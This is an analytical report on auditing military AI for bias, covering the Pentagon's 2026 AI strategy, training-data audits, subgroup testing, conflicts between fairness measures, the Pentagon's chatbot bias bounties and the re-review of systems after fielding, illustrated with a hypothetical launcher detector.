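On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy in which the Department of War (2026) redefined responsible AI. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the department declares that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place there, and bars models whose ideological "tuning" keeps them from giving "objectively truthful responses". Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and its contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

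Before this, according to GAO, responsible AI had meant the department's whole approach to designing, developing and using AI in line with its ethical principles. The new passage concerns a model's outputs and the uses its supplier allows. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that Hegseth did not define objectivity and departed from the department's earlier framework for assuring AI throughout its life cycle.

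The 90 days ended on 9 April, but no objectivity benchmarks appear to be public. They would be easier to write for factual tasks, such as detecting a launcher in a photograph, than for judgments on which honest analysts could disagree. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked, for example, what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first.

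In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI". The White House budget director's government-wide guidance on carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets two requirements for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

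Suppliers must provide their acceptable use policy, documents such as model cards, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that compare answers to paired political questions. The guidance is binding on the military departments except for national security systems, where Vought only encourages its use. US law puts command and intelligence systems in that category and generally leaves out routine personnel software. A chatbot that answers questions about leave may therefore face a stricter rule on neutrality than one that helps plan an attack.

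The 2020 principles appear to remain in force. Hegseth's strategy doesn't withdraw them, and in October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the way the Pentagon puts them into practice. But the strategy orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, which could change how officials interpret "equitable". The strategy's wording doesn't forbid checking whether a detector misses women or mistakes tankers for launchers. Such a check arguably serves the strategy's aim of truthful outputs, though a cautious programme manager might avoid anything that looks like a diversity measure.

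### What are bias checks for?

One reason to check for bias is to protect people from unequal risk. Civilians whom a model overlooks can't report the error, and an average score may not show it. A model can also repeat the same mistake across a whole theatre, rather than in one unit, as a prejudiced officer might. Acheson argued at a UN event in October 2025 that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it (*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*). The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that systems supporting military decisions could amplify biases based on age, gender, ethnicity or disability.

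The law of armed conflict gives this view some support. It requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify targets, though it doesn't mention bias. SIPRI argues that leaving some groups out of the data would breach these duties, and that negligence may be enough for a violation, even without intent. The law also forbids discrimination against people in a force's power, so a force would break a settled rule if its model led to prisoners getting worse medical care because of their religion. Whether that rule applies to choosing targets is still disputed.

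Developers need detailed data about local people to represent them well, but SIPRI warns that collecting it may mean more surveillance. The ICRC adds that wartime data can quickly lose value as the enemy adapts.

Others hold that a weapon should meet standards of performance and law, and that "fairness" is a civilian aim. A bank may want similar applicants to have similar chances of a loan, but an army has no legitimate interest in spreading mistaken attacks evenly. If a detector misses 2 per cent of civilians in one group and 10 per cent in another, developers could make it "fair" by having it miss 10 per cent of both, which would help nobody. Afina and Mannsperger report a talk by Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on how defence organisations have adapted responsible AI, putting less weight on privacy and societal well-being and more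 on reliability and safety. Their report calls this change defensible.

This argument is convincing about equality as a goal but is a weaker reason to skip the checks, because the law doesn't settle what a targeting system should look for. Some experts have argued, to SIPRI's researchers or elsewhere, that armed forces have broad discretion over their target profiles. A system could then perform exactly as specified while relying on a poor proxy.

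A third position is that a high error rate in any subgroup is an ordinary performance fault. The Ministry of Defence similarly argues that following its ethical principles will produce more effective AI. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of people without a disability and 60 per cent of people with one. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in a conflict. In a population of 1,000, that increase would raise the number of people the same model misses from 106 to 155. An engineer with no interest in fairness would still want to know about that weakness before fielding.

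This approach seems most useful for detectors, since testers can measure subgroup errors without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. It works less well for the promotion model, which could predict past boards' decisions equally well for men and women while repeating the boards' prejudice. To find that fault, someone has to question whether those decisions are a sound label.

Testing subgroups also takes more trials. Supporting a 1 per cent bound on the error rate for each of ten groups would take 3,000 independent trials without an error, instead of 300. Testers can't cover every possible group, and a group's size is a poor guide to whether to include it. Ambulances may be a tiny share of the vehicles on a road, but a false alarm on one could be among the detector's worst mistakes.

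## How are training data and models audited for bias?

Auditors start with the training data. They find out where the data came from, compare it with the conditions in which the model will be used, check the labels and look for misleading cues. Then they test the model on each subgroup, trace any large gap in performance to its cause and test again after the developers fix the problem. American and British guidance includes most of these steps, though neither prescribes this exact order.

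The launcher detector is a good subject for an audit. In its independent test, it found 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other photographs.

### Where the data came from

Developers should record each dataset's history in a data card. The Department of Defense wants the card to include the source of the data, when and why it was collected, examples of the labels, any known risks, and every change the developers made, including any synthetic images they added.

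The purpose for which training data was originally collected determines what is missing from it. Photographs taken for map-making, for example, mostly show clear weather around midday, since map-makers avoid cloud and long shadows. Cleaning the data can also remove the cases an army most needs. If snowstorms caused most of the blur in a set of photographs, deleting the blurred ones would make the model worse in snow.

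Britain's Ministry of Defence requires teams to record the origin of data from collection until it enters the AI system. For the launcher detector, the card might list 16,000 training photographs, 8,000 of them with a launcher, and show that 6,000 of those 8,000 were taken at one test range over two summers. An auditor would already suspect that the detector relies on features of that place or season to recognise launchers.

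### Comparing the data with the theatre

Next, the auditors compare the photographs with the conditions the army expects. The Ministry of Defence advises that training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. "Accurate" applies to the camera as well as the labels, because a model trained on one sensor's images may perform badly on another's.

Suppose the army expects 40 per cent of its flights to be over snow, but only 640 of the 16,000 training photographs, or 4 per cent, show any. Snow is clearly under-represented. But matching the field's proportions exactly would also be a mistake, because only one field photograph in 100 shows a launcher, and a training set with the same proportions would have just 160 photographs of launchers. Both ministries accept that developers may need to over-represent rare things.

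Over-representation is also a risk, which the Department of Defense calls "giraffing". A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes, and too few without them, starts to detect giraffes where there are none. If developers added thousands of snow photographs that all showed a launcher, the detector could learn to raise an alarm at snow.

Software can do some of the comparison. The CDAO funded DataEval, a toolkit that includes checks on a dataset's balance and coverage. But these checks depend on what people recorded about each image, and DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* explains that judging representativeness also takes knowledge of the field. If nobody noted which lorries carried water, for example, a program can't count them. The Department of Defense considers bias especially hard to detect when the data don't identify the affected group. Auditors may therefore have to add the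 missing tags to a sample by hand.

### Checking the labels

The auditors check the labels by having a second person relabel a sample without seeing the original answers. They might choose 500 photographs of lorries on public roads, where a wrong label could do the most harm. The two labellers might agree that 40 of the lorries are launchers and 420 are not, and disagree about the other 40, with each calling a different 20 of them launchers.

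They agree on 92 per cent of the photographs, which sounds good. But each labeller marked only 12 per cent of the photographs as launchers, so two people guessing at those rates would agree about 79 per cent of the time (0.12² + 0.88²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.62

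A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. There is no universal pass mark, and the disagreements are usually more informative than the score. Here, 28 of the 40 disagreements might involve tanker lorries. A vehicle expert reviews these and finds that all 28 are tankers but that the original labeller had marked 18 of them as launchers, so the developers had been training the model to classify some tankers as launchers.

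Two labellers who share the same wrong idea will agree, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Choosing a second labeller with a different background, such as someone who grew up in a farming district, helps, but including photographs of vehicles the army parked itself helps more, because the army already knows the correct labels.

### Looking for stand-ins

The auditors then look for anything in the photographs that predicts the label but isn't part of a launcher. The obvious candidate is the test range's pale concrete, which appears in 6,000 of the 8,000 launcher photographs and 400 of the 8,000 others. A program that looked only for concrete would label 85 per cent of the photographs correctly.

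Auditors can measure such a link with mutual information, which is how much one fact reveals about another. OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial* describes a function that calculates it between each recorded factor and each class of object. For the concrete, it is about 0.42 bits. Zero would mean that the ground revealed nothing about the label, and 1 bit would mean that it revealed the label completely. The figure shows that the model could have relied on the ground to predict the label, but auditors have to test the model to find out whether it did.

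A model can score well at recognising military vehicles while relying partly on the background. In the late 1990s, two Pentagon research agencies released MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers still use it to compare recognition software. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Zhou et al., 2026) tested a model that scored 98 per cent on these images. Its score fell to 33 per cent when the background was removed. When the vehicle was hidden instead, it scored 27 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

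Part of the first drop may have occurred because the model had never seen a vehicle on a blank background. The second result is harder to dismiss, because a model that can't see the vehicle should have no basis for its answer. The 2026 study reproduced the background effect with a modern network.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that, for four of the vehicle types, the part of the image containing the vehicle counted against the right answer in the model it examined. It also found that reliance on the background varied with the model's structure and how researchers trained it. Two models trained on the same images can therefore differ in bias, and auditors who check only the data will miss the difference.

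Some of the cues a model uses as stand-ins for its real target are hard to locate. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that cues linked to demographic bias can be spread across an image, and their location can vary from one image to the next. Covering parts of an image may therefore fail to reveal them.

### Scoring the model by subgroup

Broken down by subgroup, the detector's results on the independent test set look like this:

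| Photographs | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in desert | 800 | 760 | 95% recall |
| Launcher in snow | 200 | 140 | 70% recall |
| All launchers | 1,000 | 900 | 90% recall |
| Tanker lorry | 100 | 40 | 40% false alarms |
| Bus | 150 | 3 | 2% false alarms |
| Everything else | 750 | 7 | 1% false alarms |
| All without a launcher | 1,000 | 50 | 5% false alarms |

The overall recall of 90 per cent is an average over four times as many desert photographs as snow ones, and it differs from the model's recall in either terrain. In a theatre where 80 per cent of the launchers were in snow, the same model would find only 75 per cent of all launchers.

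Small subgroups give uncertain figures. For a recall of r measured on n independent photographs, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.7 and n = 200, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so recall in snow is probably between 64 and 76 per cent, which is clearly worse than in the desert. If the testers had only 20 snow photographs and the detector found the launcher in 14 of them, recall would still be 70 per cent, but the margin would be about 20 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and an official could not tell whether there was a serious weakness. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 900 snow photographs, or more if many came from the same flight.

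Auditors who check many subgroups will also find some gaps that are due to chance. If a model performed equally well on 20 separate subgroups, there would still be a 64 per cent chance of at least one result outside its 95 per cent range. A surprising gap in a small subgroup therefore needs to be checked on a second sample before anyone spends money on it. The difference between 40 per cent for tankers and 2 per cent for buses, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

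The two weaknesses put different people at risk. When the detector misses a launcher in snow, the danger falls mostly on the army's own soldiers and anyone else within range of the launcher's rockets. Mistaking a tanker for a launcher endangers the driver, people nearby, and the villages waiting for the water. The army has a strong incentive to find the first kind of error and will probably hear about it, but it may never hear about the second.

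### Finding the cause and repairing it

A model might score low in snow because the launchers are impossible to see, because it had too few examples, or because it relies on a cue that snow covers up. Each cause requires a different repair, so the auditors need to know which it is.

The engineers could first give the same 200 photographs to experienced analysts. If the analysts found 92 per cent of the launchers, most were visible and the fault was in the model. Next, the engineers could cut launchers out of desert photographs and paste them onto grass or gravel. If recall fell from 95 to 75 per cent even without snow in the images, the model was probably relying on the ground. That would fit the audit of the data, since desert sand looks much like pale concrete. They should also paste some launchers back onto sand to check whether the pasting itself confused the model.

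Adding snow photographs might then help less than expected, because the model could learn a second kind of background. Researchers working on MSTAR have tried training on the vehicle alone and swapping in different backgrounds during training. For the launcher detector, the developers might combine swapped backgrounds with new snow photographs, some with launchers and some without. For the tankers, they would first correct the labels.

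Other fixes don't involve training. The army could lower the alarm threshold over snow, which would find more launchers but also cause more false alarms there. Or it could leave the model unchanged and approve it only for desert. That requires no engineering work and may be the best choice if a unit needs the software next month, provided someone can prevent its use elsewhere.

After the repair, the testers need new photographs, since the engineers have studied the old ones closely, and they need enough of them to measure the improvement reliably. If the old version found 70 per cent of launchers in 200 photographs and the new one found 80 per cent in a different 200, the margin of error on that ten-point gain would be about 8 points, so the real gain could be very small. A better test is to run both versions on the same new photographs and count the launchers that only one of them found.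 The testers should also repeat the desert, tanker and bus tests, since a repair for one subgroup can worsen results for another. The whole audit may need repeating after fielding, when the data change.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Once the auditors have scores for each group, someone may ask the developers to make them equal. With stress fractures in recruits, men and women had the same recall and false-alarm rate but different precision. The reason lies in the formula for precision. If p is the share of photographs with a launcher, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, it can be rearranged as:

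precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

The left side is the number of correct alarms for each false one. If r and f are the same for two groups but p differs, precision must differ too. To equalise precision, the developers have to let r or f differ between the groups. The exceptions are models that raise no false alarms or find nothing.

Suppose the army flies the detector over two valleys and takes 10,000 photographs of each. Launchers appear in 1,000 photographs of the northern valley and 100 of the southern one.

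| | North | South, same threshold | South, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 900 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 | 30 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% | 67% |

If the threshold is the same in both valleys, an innocent vehicle is equally likely to be flagged in either. But about five of every six alarms in the south are wrong, and an analyst who moves there from the north may believe too many of them. Raising the threshold in the south makes an alarm equally likely to be correct in both valleys. However, the detector then misses 40 southern launchers instead of 10, and an innocent vehicle in the north is about 16 times as likely to be flagged as one in the south.

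Both arrangements are mathematically valid, and more data won't settle the choice between them. Precision matters most to an analyst deciding whether to trust an alarm, while recall matters most to soldiers within range of the launchers. For a civilian driver, the most important measure is the false-alarm rate, the chance of coming under suspicion while doing nothing wrong.

The official who will accept the residual risk seems best placed to choose the measure of fairness, with advice from future users and from a lawyer who can speak for civilians, since civilians have no part in the process. Developers often make this choice by default when they set a threshold, but they shouldn't. The Department of Defense observes that developers generally can't work out for themselves which errors are acceptable in a mission. The official should choose before seeing the results because, with three measures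 available, it is easy to find one afterwards on which the model looks fair.

The official should also ask where the figures for p came from. If the army has searched the north much more thoroughly than elsewhere, it will have found more launchers there even if the north doesn't have more of them.

### Audits the Pentagon has run

The best-known public exercises concern chatbots. In January 2024, the CDAO announced two "bias bounties", in which members of the public compete for prizes by trying to find bias in an AI system. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that the office wanted new ways to audit algorithms, beginning with the risks of large language models. According to MeriTalk (2024), the first bounty ran from 29 January to 27 February and focused on open-source chatbots. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it with the CDAO.

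*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, from securingdev, is the winner's account of a contest to find bias in an AI chat system. Participants typed prompts based on plausible military uses into a chat window and reported any answer that favoured or disadvantaged a legally protected group. The first 35 people with five valid findings went on to compete for the prize money, most of which went to the top three.

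The winner submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that superior officers were men, and preferred companies led by men with English-sounding names when choosing between proposals. It also favoured young men when picking people for a medical study, even though the prompt told it to choose a varied group.

In one test, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. There are ten possible trios, so the odds of this happening at random are about one in a billion, though the blog gives them as less than 0.06 per cent. But repetition alone shows only that the model is consistent, and it might have been picking the best candidates each time. To show bias, a tester has to change a single detail, such as a candidate's sex, and see whether the choice changes. securingdev describes moving towards that method as the contest went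 on.

One competitor, who had points at stake, reported that the organisers had trouble deciding what counted as bias. By this account, they had no established categories for scoring findings and rejected some answers because the model had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely", including one that described women as likely to be caretakers in the home. The difficulty is believable. If judges can't agree on what bias is, the number of findings depends mostly on their scoring rules.

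The second exercise was larger and closer to real use. In autumn 2024, the CDAO and the military health service had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts try to expose faults in three popular language models, a practice called red-teaming. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) explains that the volunteers used fictional patients to test the models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The organisers hid the models' names from the volunteers to prevent bias in the evaluation.

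The participants produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but gave few details and didn't name the models. Almost a year later, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) described what appears to be the same study, with over 800 such findings, as still unpublished.

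The 800 problems the volunteers found don't give an error rate without the number of conversations they held. They would have found a problem in about one in ten of 8,000 conversations, but only one in a hundred of 80,000. The public figures also don't separate bias from other faults or compare the three models. Red-teaming is good at discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test. To measure how often they occur, testers would need a fixed set of cases, such as the same fictional patient described once as a man and once as a woman. The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers, which would be more useful than the count. It also planned a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

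No armed force appears to have published a bias audit of a targeting or surveillance model, although these are the systems most likely to get a civilian killed. The MSTAR studies come closest, but they are academic tests of research models on old public images. The public evidence is about chatbots that summarise medical notes. Armed forces may well audit targeting and surveillance models in secret.

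### What gets in the way

Secrecy is one obstacle to auditing. Under British policy, a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification, so only people with the right clearance can audit it. An army can still use cleared auditors from outside the project, and could publish their methods and a summary without revealing where the detector is weak. An enemy could use a list of the conditions in which it misses launchers, but would probably gain much less from learning that the army had tested for false alarms on water tankers.

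Companies also protect their data and models as trade secrets. Besides writing access into the contract, the army can ask for bids with different levels of openness, as the Department of Defense suggests. It can then see what secrecy costs. For example, a company might charge $2 million less if it could keep its training data secret, but if the army then had to spend $3 million on extra trials, it would lose $1 million overall.

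Auditors can do a good deal without full access. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a toolkit from the German company IABG that checks datasets for bias and tests models. Most of its methods need only labelled images, details of the test scenarios and the ability to feed images to the model and see its outputs. The programme's trusted agent, who helps maintain the test data, could protect both sides by running the developer's sealed model on photographs the developer had never seen and reporting the scores for snow, tankers and buses. These scores can reveal a gap but often not its cause, so the developer would still have to open its training data or find the fault itself.

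The scarcity of enemy equipment is harder to solve with a contract. An army might have 8,000 photographs of launchers but only three actual launchers, and a model can learn the dents and fittings of those three. The standard MSTAR test has this weakness. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that the vehicles in the test images mostly have the same serial numbers as those in the training images, seen from different angles. Harder versions of the test use other variants. The developers of the launcher detector could train it on two of the launchers and test it on the third. The score would probably be lower but would better reflect how the detector performs on launchers it hasn't seen, though one vehicle is still a poor sample of an enemy's fleet.

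Developers often fill such gaps with synthetic images, which reflect their makers' assumptions. If the artists who drew launchers in snow never drew wheel tracks, the model may fail to recognise a launcher that has just driven into position. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI can respond to different features of an image than a person would, so images that look right to an expert may still mislead the model. The Department of Defense suggests principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of data varies. If real photographs vary mostly in lighting and synthetic ones mostly in vehicle position, something is wrong with the synthetic set. The European Defence Agency's working group wants real data from several uses before a project moves past the proof-of-concept stage, even if the synthetic data match the real data well. Synthetic images seem most useful for finding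 possible weaknesses, which testers can then measure with real photographs.

American testers also lack detailed rules. Pentagon policy requires programmes to verify and validate the data behind a model and to have those data accredited for a particular use. But in February 2025, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, there was no official guidance on how to do so. Under the guidebook, testers should check that data are free from unwanted bias, yet its discussion of turning the Pentagon's five ethical principles into testable requirements omits "equitable".

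Records of who was harmed are the hardest gap to fill. An audit before fielding predicts errors, and those predictions can be checked only against records from operations. If a strike destroys a tanker that is then reported as a launcher, the error is recorded as a success and may even be used as a training label. British policy requires clearly signposted ways for people to seek redress when AI may affect their well-being. This could work for a soldier denied promotion because of a model's output, but a driver in a war zone is unlikely to know that software was involved.

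Partial records can be misleading too. Suppose mistaken strikes hit 20 vehicles near a city and 20 in remote villages, but investigators look into ten of the city cases and only one of the village cases. An auditor who relied on their files would conclude that mistaken strikes were rarer in the villages. Armed forces can reduce this problem by keeping the image behind every alarm that led to an attack, and by investigating a random sample of strikes instead of waiting for complaints.

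## How are systems re-reviewed after fielding?

An approval rests on tests in particular conditions, but an army may later use the same software in different ones. Suppose it approves the launcher detector after a test in which 20 per cent of scenes were snowy, then sends it to a northern theatre where 80 per cent are. The detector finds a smaller share of launchers in snow than in the desert, so its expected recall falls from 90 per cent to 75 per cent.

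Anyone with the subgroup scores from the audit could have worked this out before the move. But someone needs to be responsible for checking those scores and have a reason to do so at the right time.

### What sets off a review

A review can follow a schedule or respond to an event. A yearly review catches slow changes that nobody thought worth reporting, but it can come late. If the detector goes north a month after its yearly review, it runs at 75 per cent for eleven months before the next one. With 1,000 photographs of launchers a month, it would miss 1,650 more than the unit expected from the approval.

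An event can prompt a review within days if someone notices it. Retraining the model, adding a data feed or fitting a new camera leaves paperwork. So does a move to another theatre, though those records may be held by a different office from the one that maintains the model. A new use is easier to overlook. The army approved the detector to alert analysts, who rejected nine in ten of its false alarms. If a busy headquarters starts passing alarms straight to its artillery, the approval no longer covers what the unit is doing, even though the model and the photographs have not changed.

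The users can change as well. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, tells teams to watch for drift and for operators who lose their skills or misuse the system. An analyst who has spent a year checking alarms may no longer be good at finding launchers without them.

An incident, such as a false alarm on a marked ambulance, should always lead to an inquiry into that case, but it doesn't always discredit the earlier tests. Suppose a system raised no false alarms in 300 trials, which supported an error rate below 1 per cent. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the next 20 ambulances would be 18 per cent. The chance of three or more would be about one in 1,000, so three false alarms should persuade the army that its tests didn't represent conditions in the theatre.

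### What the rules require

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to set the criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must include the monitoring plan and list the measures that testers will repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Once the system is in service, testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift", record unexpected outcomes, and support ways to alert operators, disengage the system, or revert to an earlier version or a safer mode.

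The manual sets no drift measure, alarm level or interval between checks. A programme could therefore adopt a trigger such as "a major change in the operating environment", and a staff officer would have to judge whether snow counts as one. A trigger such as "snow in more than 30 per cent of a month's photographs" would leave much less room for dispute. The faster purchasing routes also generally have no follow-on tests, so a trigger could be met when nobody had planned or paid for a new test.

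The toolkit gives a longer list of reasons to repeat an assessment, including new functions, training data outside the original scope, and changes in the political setting. It also quotes a stricter rule from the directive on autonomous weapons, which would apply if the detector chose targets for a gun by itself. Under that rule, a variant has to go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials reviewed. A move from desert to snow might well qualify, but the rule sets no threshold for "substantially".

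In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including performance standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The act seems to guarantee only one assessment of each major system.

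The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 text, would require timelines for periodically re-evaluating approved systems. It would also require reports to Congress every six months on which systems officials had approved, restricted or suspended, and create a programme for reporting AI incidents. But the bill also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after material changes to their software, models, data or setting, so it could lead to more reviews, quicker ones, or both.

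The existing rules may not last. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum on the weapons directive also orders a sweeping revision of earlier guardrails on military AI.

Under the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, the move north could count as a material change. The team would then have to repeat the ethical risk assessment, and a higher rating could send the decision to a more senior official. Teams must also monitor whether the surroundings are still inside the operating envelope and whether performance is still acceptable. For the detector, the team can check the surroundings mostly by counting snow scenes. Checking performance is far harder, because someone has to know which photographs really show a launcher.

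After retraining a system, a British team must test both the old behaviour and the new. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another. For example, it may get worse in the desert as it improves in snow. Users must take part in the testing. The yearly statements of ethical assurance add little to this re-review because they cover whole organisations.

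### Measuring drift

Neither country's rules name a measure, but a common one is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of data a model now receives with the mix in an earlier set. For each category, take the new share minus the old share and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. Then add up the results:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

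| Terrain | Share in approval test | Share in the north | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 × ln(0.25) = 0.83 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 × ln(4) = 0.83 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |

Users of the index often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The detector's new theatre scores 1.66, so a program that read the terrain from a map could flag the shift after the first few weeks of flights. The Pentagon has software for such comparisons. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, lists a library that measures the similarity, drift and complexity of datasets.

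The PSI measures how much the data have changed, and that change may or may not harm the model's performance. If the army had approved the detector on data with 80 per cent snow and then moved it to a theatre with 20 per cent, the PSI would also be 1.66, but expected recall would rise from 75 to 90 per cent.

It can also stay at zero while the model gets much worse. Suppose the enemy in the north starts covering launchers with white netting, and recall in snow drops from 70 per cent to 40, bringing overall recall down to 51 per cent. The share of snow is the same as last month, so an index based on terrain doesn't detect this kind of drift.

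Small groups have little effect on the index. If tanker lorries went from 1 per cent of the photographs to 3 per cent, the PSI for tankers against everything else would be about 0.02, which is below the usual alarm level. But the detector wrongly flags 40 per cent of tankers, so its false alarms on them would rise from 400 to 1,200 in every 100,000 photographs, a serious change for the drivers.

A unit can count alarms without knowing the right answers, but the count is a poor way to detect a drop in recall when targets are rare. In 100,000 photographs with 1,000 launchers, the detector raised 5,850 alarms at its original recall. If recall falls to 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate stays the same, it raises 5,700. The detector misses 150 more launchers, but the number of alarms falls by less than 3 per cent, which the unit could mistake for normal weekly variation.

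The alarm can also go off by chance. If a unit flies ten times a week and expects two of those flights to be over snow, five or more will be over snow in about one week in thirty, which is enough to push the PSI above 0.25. Measuring over longer periods gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones. It would probably be sensible to combine several indices, covering terrain, vehicle types and the model's own scores, and to measure recall again after an alarm. Recall can also change without setting off an alarm.

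### Repeating the bias checks

The tanker example shows why subgroup scores need to be measured again along with the average. The Ministry of Defence's ethical principles cover unintended bias that arises as systems "learn, change or are redeployed", so a British team can't rely on the audit it did before approval. The Department of Defense's manual lists bias among the things to track during training and testing, but its passages on monitoring in service mention only drift and performance. An American programme that wants continuing bias checks should write them into its own monitoring plan.

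Those checks need limits that the army has set in advance. Suppose the developers retrain the detector for the north, and the testers run the new version on fresh photographs in the same proportions as before:

| Measure | Limit | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in desert | At least 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Recall in snow | At least 80% | 70% | 86% |
| False alarms on tankers | At most 10% | 40% | 6% |
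| False alarms on buses | At most 5% | 2% | 10% |
| False alarms on everything else | At most 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected recall in the north | At least 85% | 75% | 88% |
| All false alarms | At most 5% | 5% | 3% |

The new version is better on both averages but fails on buses. An official who saw only the last two rows would release it, and bus passengers would be five times as likely as before to come under suspicion. If each subgroup has its own limit, either the developers have to fix the fault before release or the official has to accept it openly.

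When a detector moves to a new region, the army needs to test it on new subgroups as well as the old ones. The desert audit looked closely at water tankers because the detector confused them with launchers. In the north, the vehicles that resemble a launcher might be snowploughs and timber lorries, which the original test set never included. The army needs someone who knows the region to suggest new subgroups before the first flights, and it needs photographs of the vehicles in them.

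New training data also need an audit before developers use them, with the same checks of origin, coverage, labels and stand-ins as the first set. Field data can be worse than test-range data because units collect them for other purposes. For example, a unit might have saved only the snow photographs in which it found a launcher.

### When a model trains on its own detections

The easiest source of new labels is the detector's output, which analysts have already checked. In the earlier example, analysts reviewed the alarms from 100,000 photographs and reported 855 real launchers and 495 other vehicles that they mistook for launchers. If the developers label all 1,350 as launchers, about 37 per cent of those labels are wrong. They also label the remaining 145 launchers, which the detector missed or the analysts rejected, as examples of scenes without a launcher.

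Retraining on these folders reinforces both kinds of mistake. The model learns to identify certain lorries as launchers and to miss the launchers that are hardest to see. The next version flags more of those lorries, some analysts accept the false detections, and the labels get worse again. The flight plan can add to this feedback loop. If commanders send drones mostly to places with earlier detections, the new data will come mostly from those places, whether or not they have the most launchers.

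Testing on the same labels would hide the problem. A photograph could get the label "launcher" only if the detector had flagged it, so the old version would have 100 per cent recall on a test set made this way. The army should keep some test photographs that are labelled independently of the detector, such as photographs of vehicles it parked itself. For training, it could have analysts label a random selection of photographs without seeing the model's output.

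Officials often use "feedback loop" to mean something desirable. CDAO's checklist, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, includes a question about whether organisations have feedback loops to refine their models from evaluation results and changing needs. Pomales (2025), in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, similarly wants designers to specify how users can correct a model's recommendations. Such corrections help reduce false alarms. But an analyst who sees only flagged photographs can't correct a miss, so false alarms will fall more than misses unless someone also checks the unflagged photographs.

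An enemy who suspected that the army trained on its own detections could exploit the loop by parking decoys under the drones' flight paths, which the army's analysts might then label as real targets. The National Academies warn that new operational data can reduce a model's performance if the data are corrupted or poisoned.

### When nobody learns the right answer

The largest obstacle to re-review is that an army in combat often never finds out what was in the images its AI system analysed. It may never learn whether a vehicle that drove off under the trees was a launcher, whereas a bank learns within months whether a borrower repaid and can compare this with its model's prediction. Armies have several partial solutions, each covering a different part of the problem.

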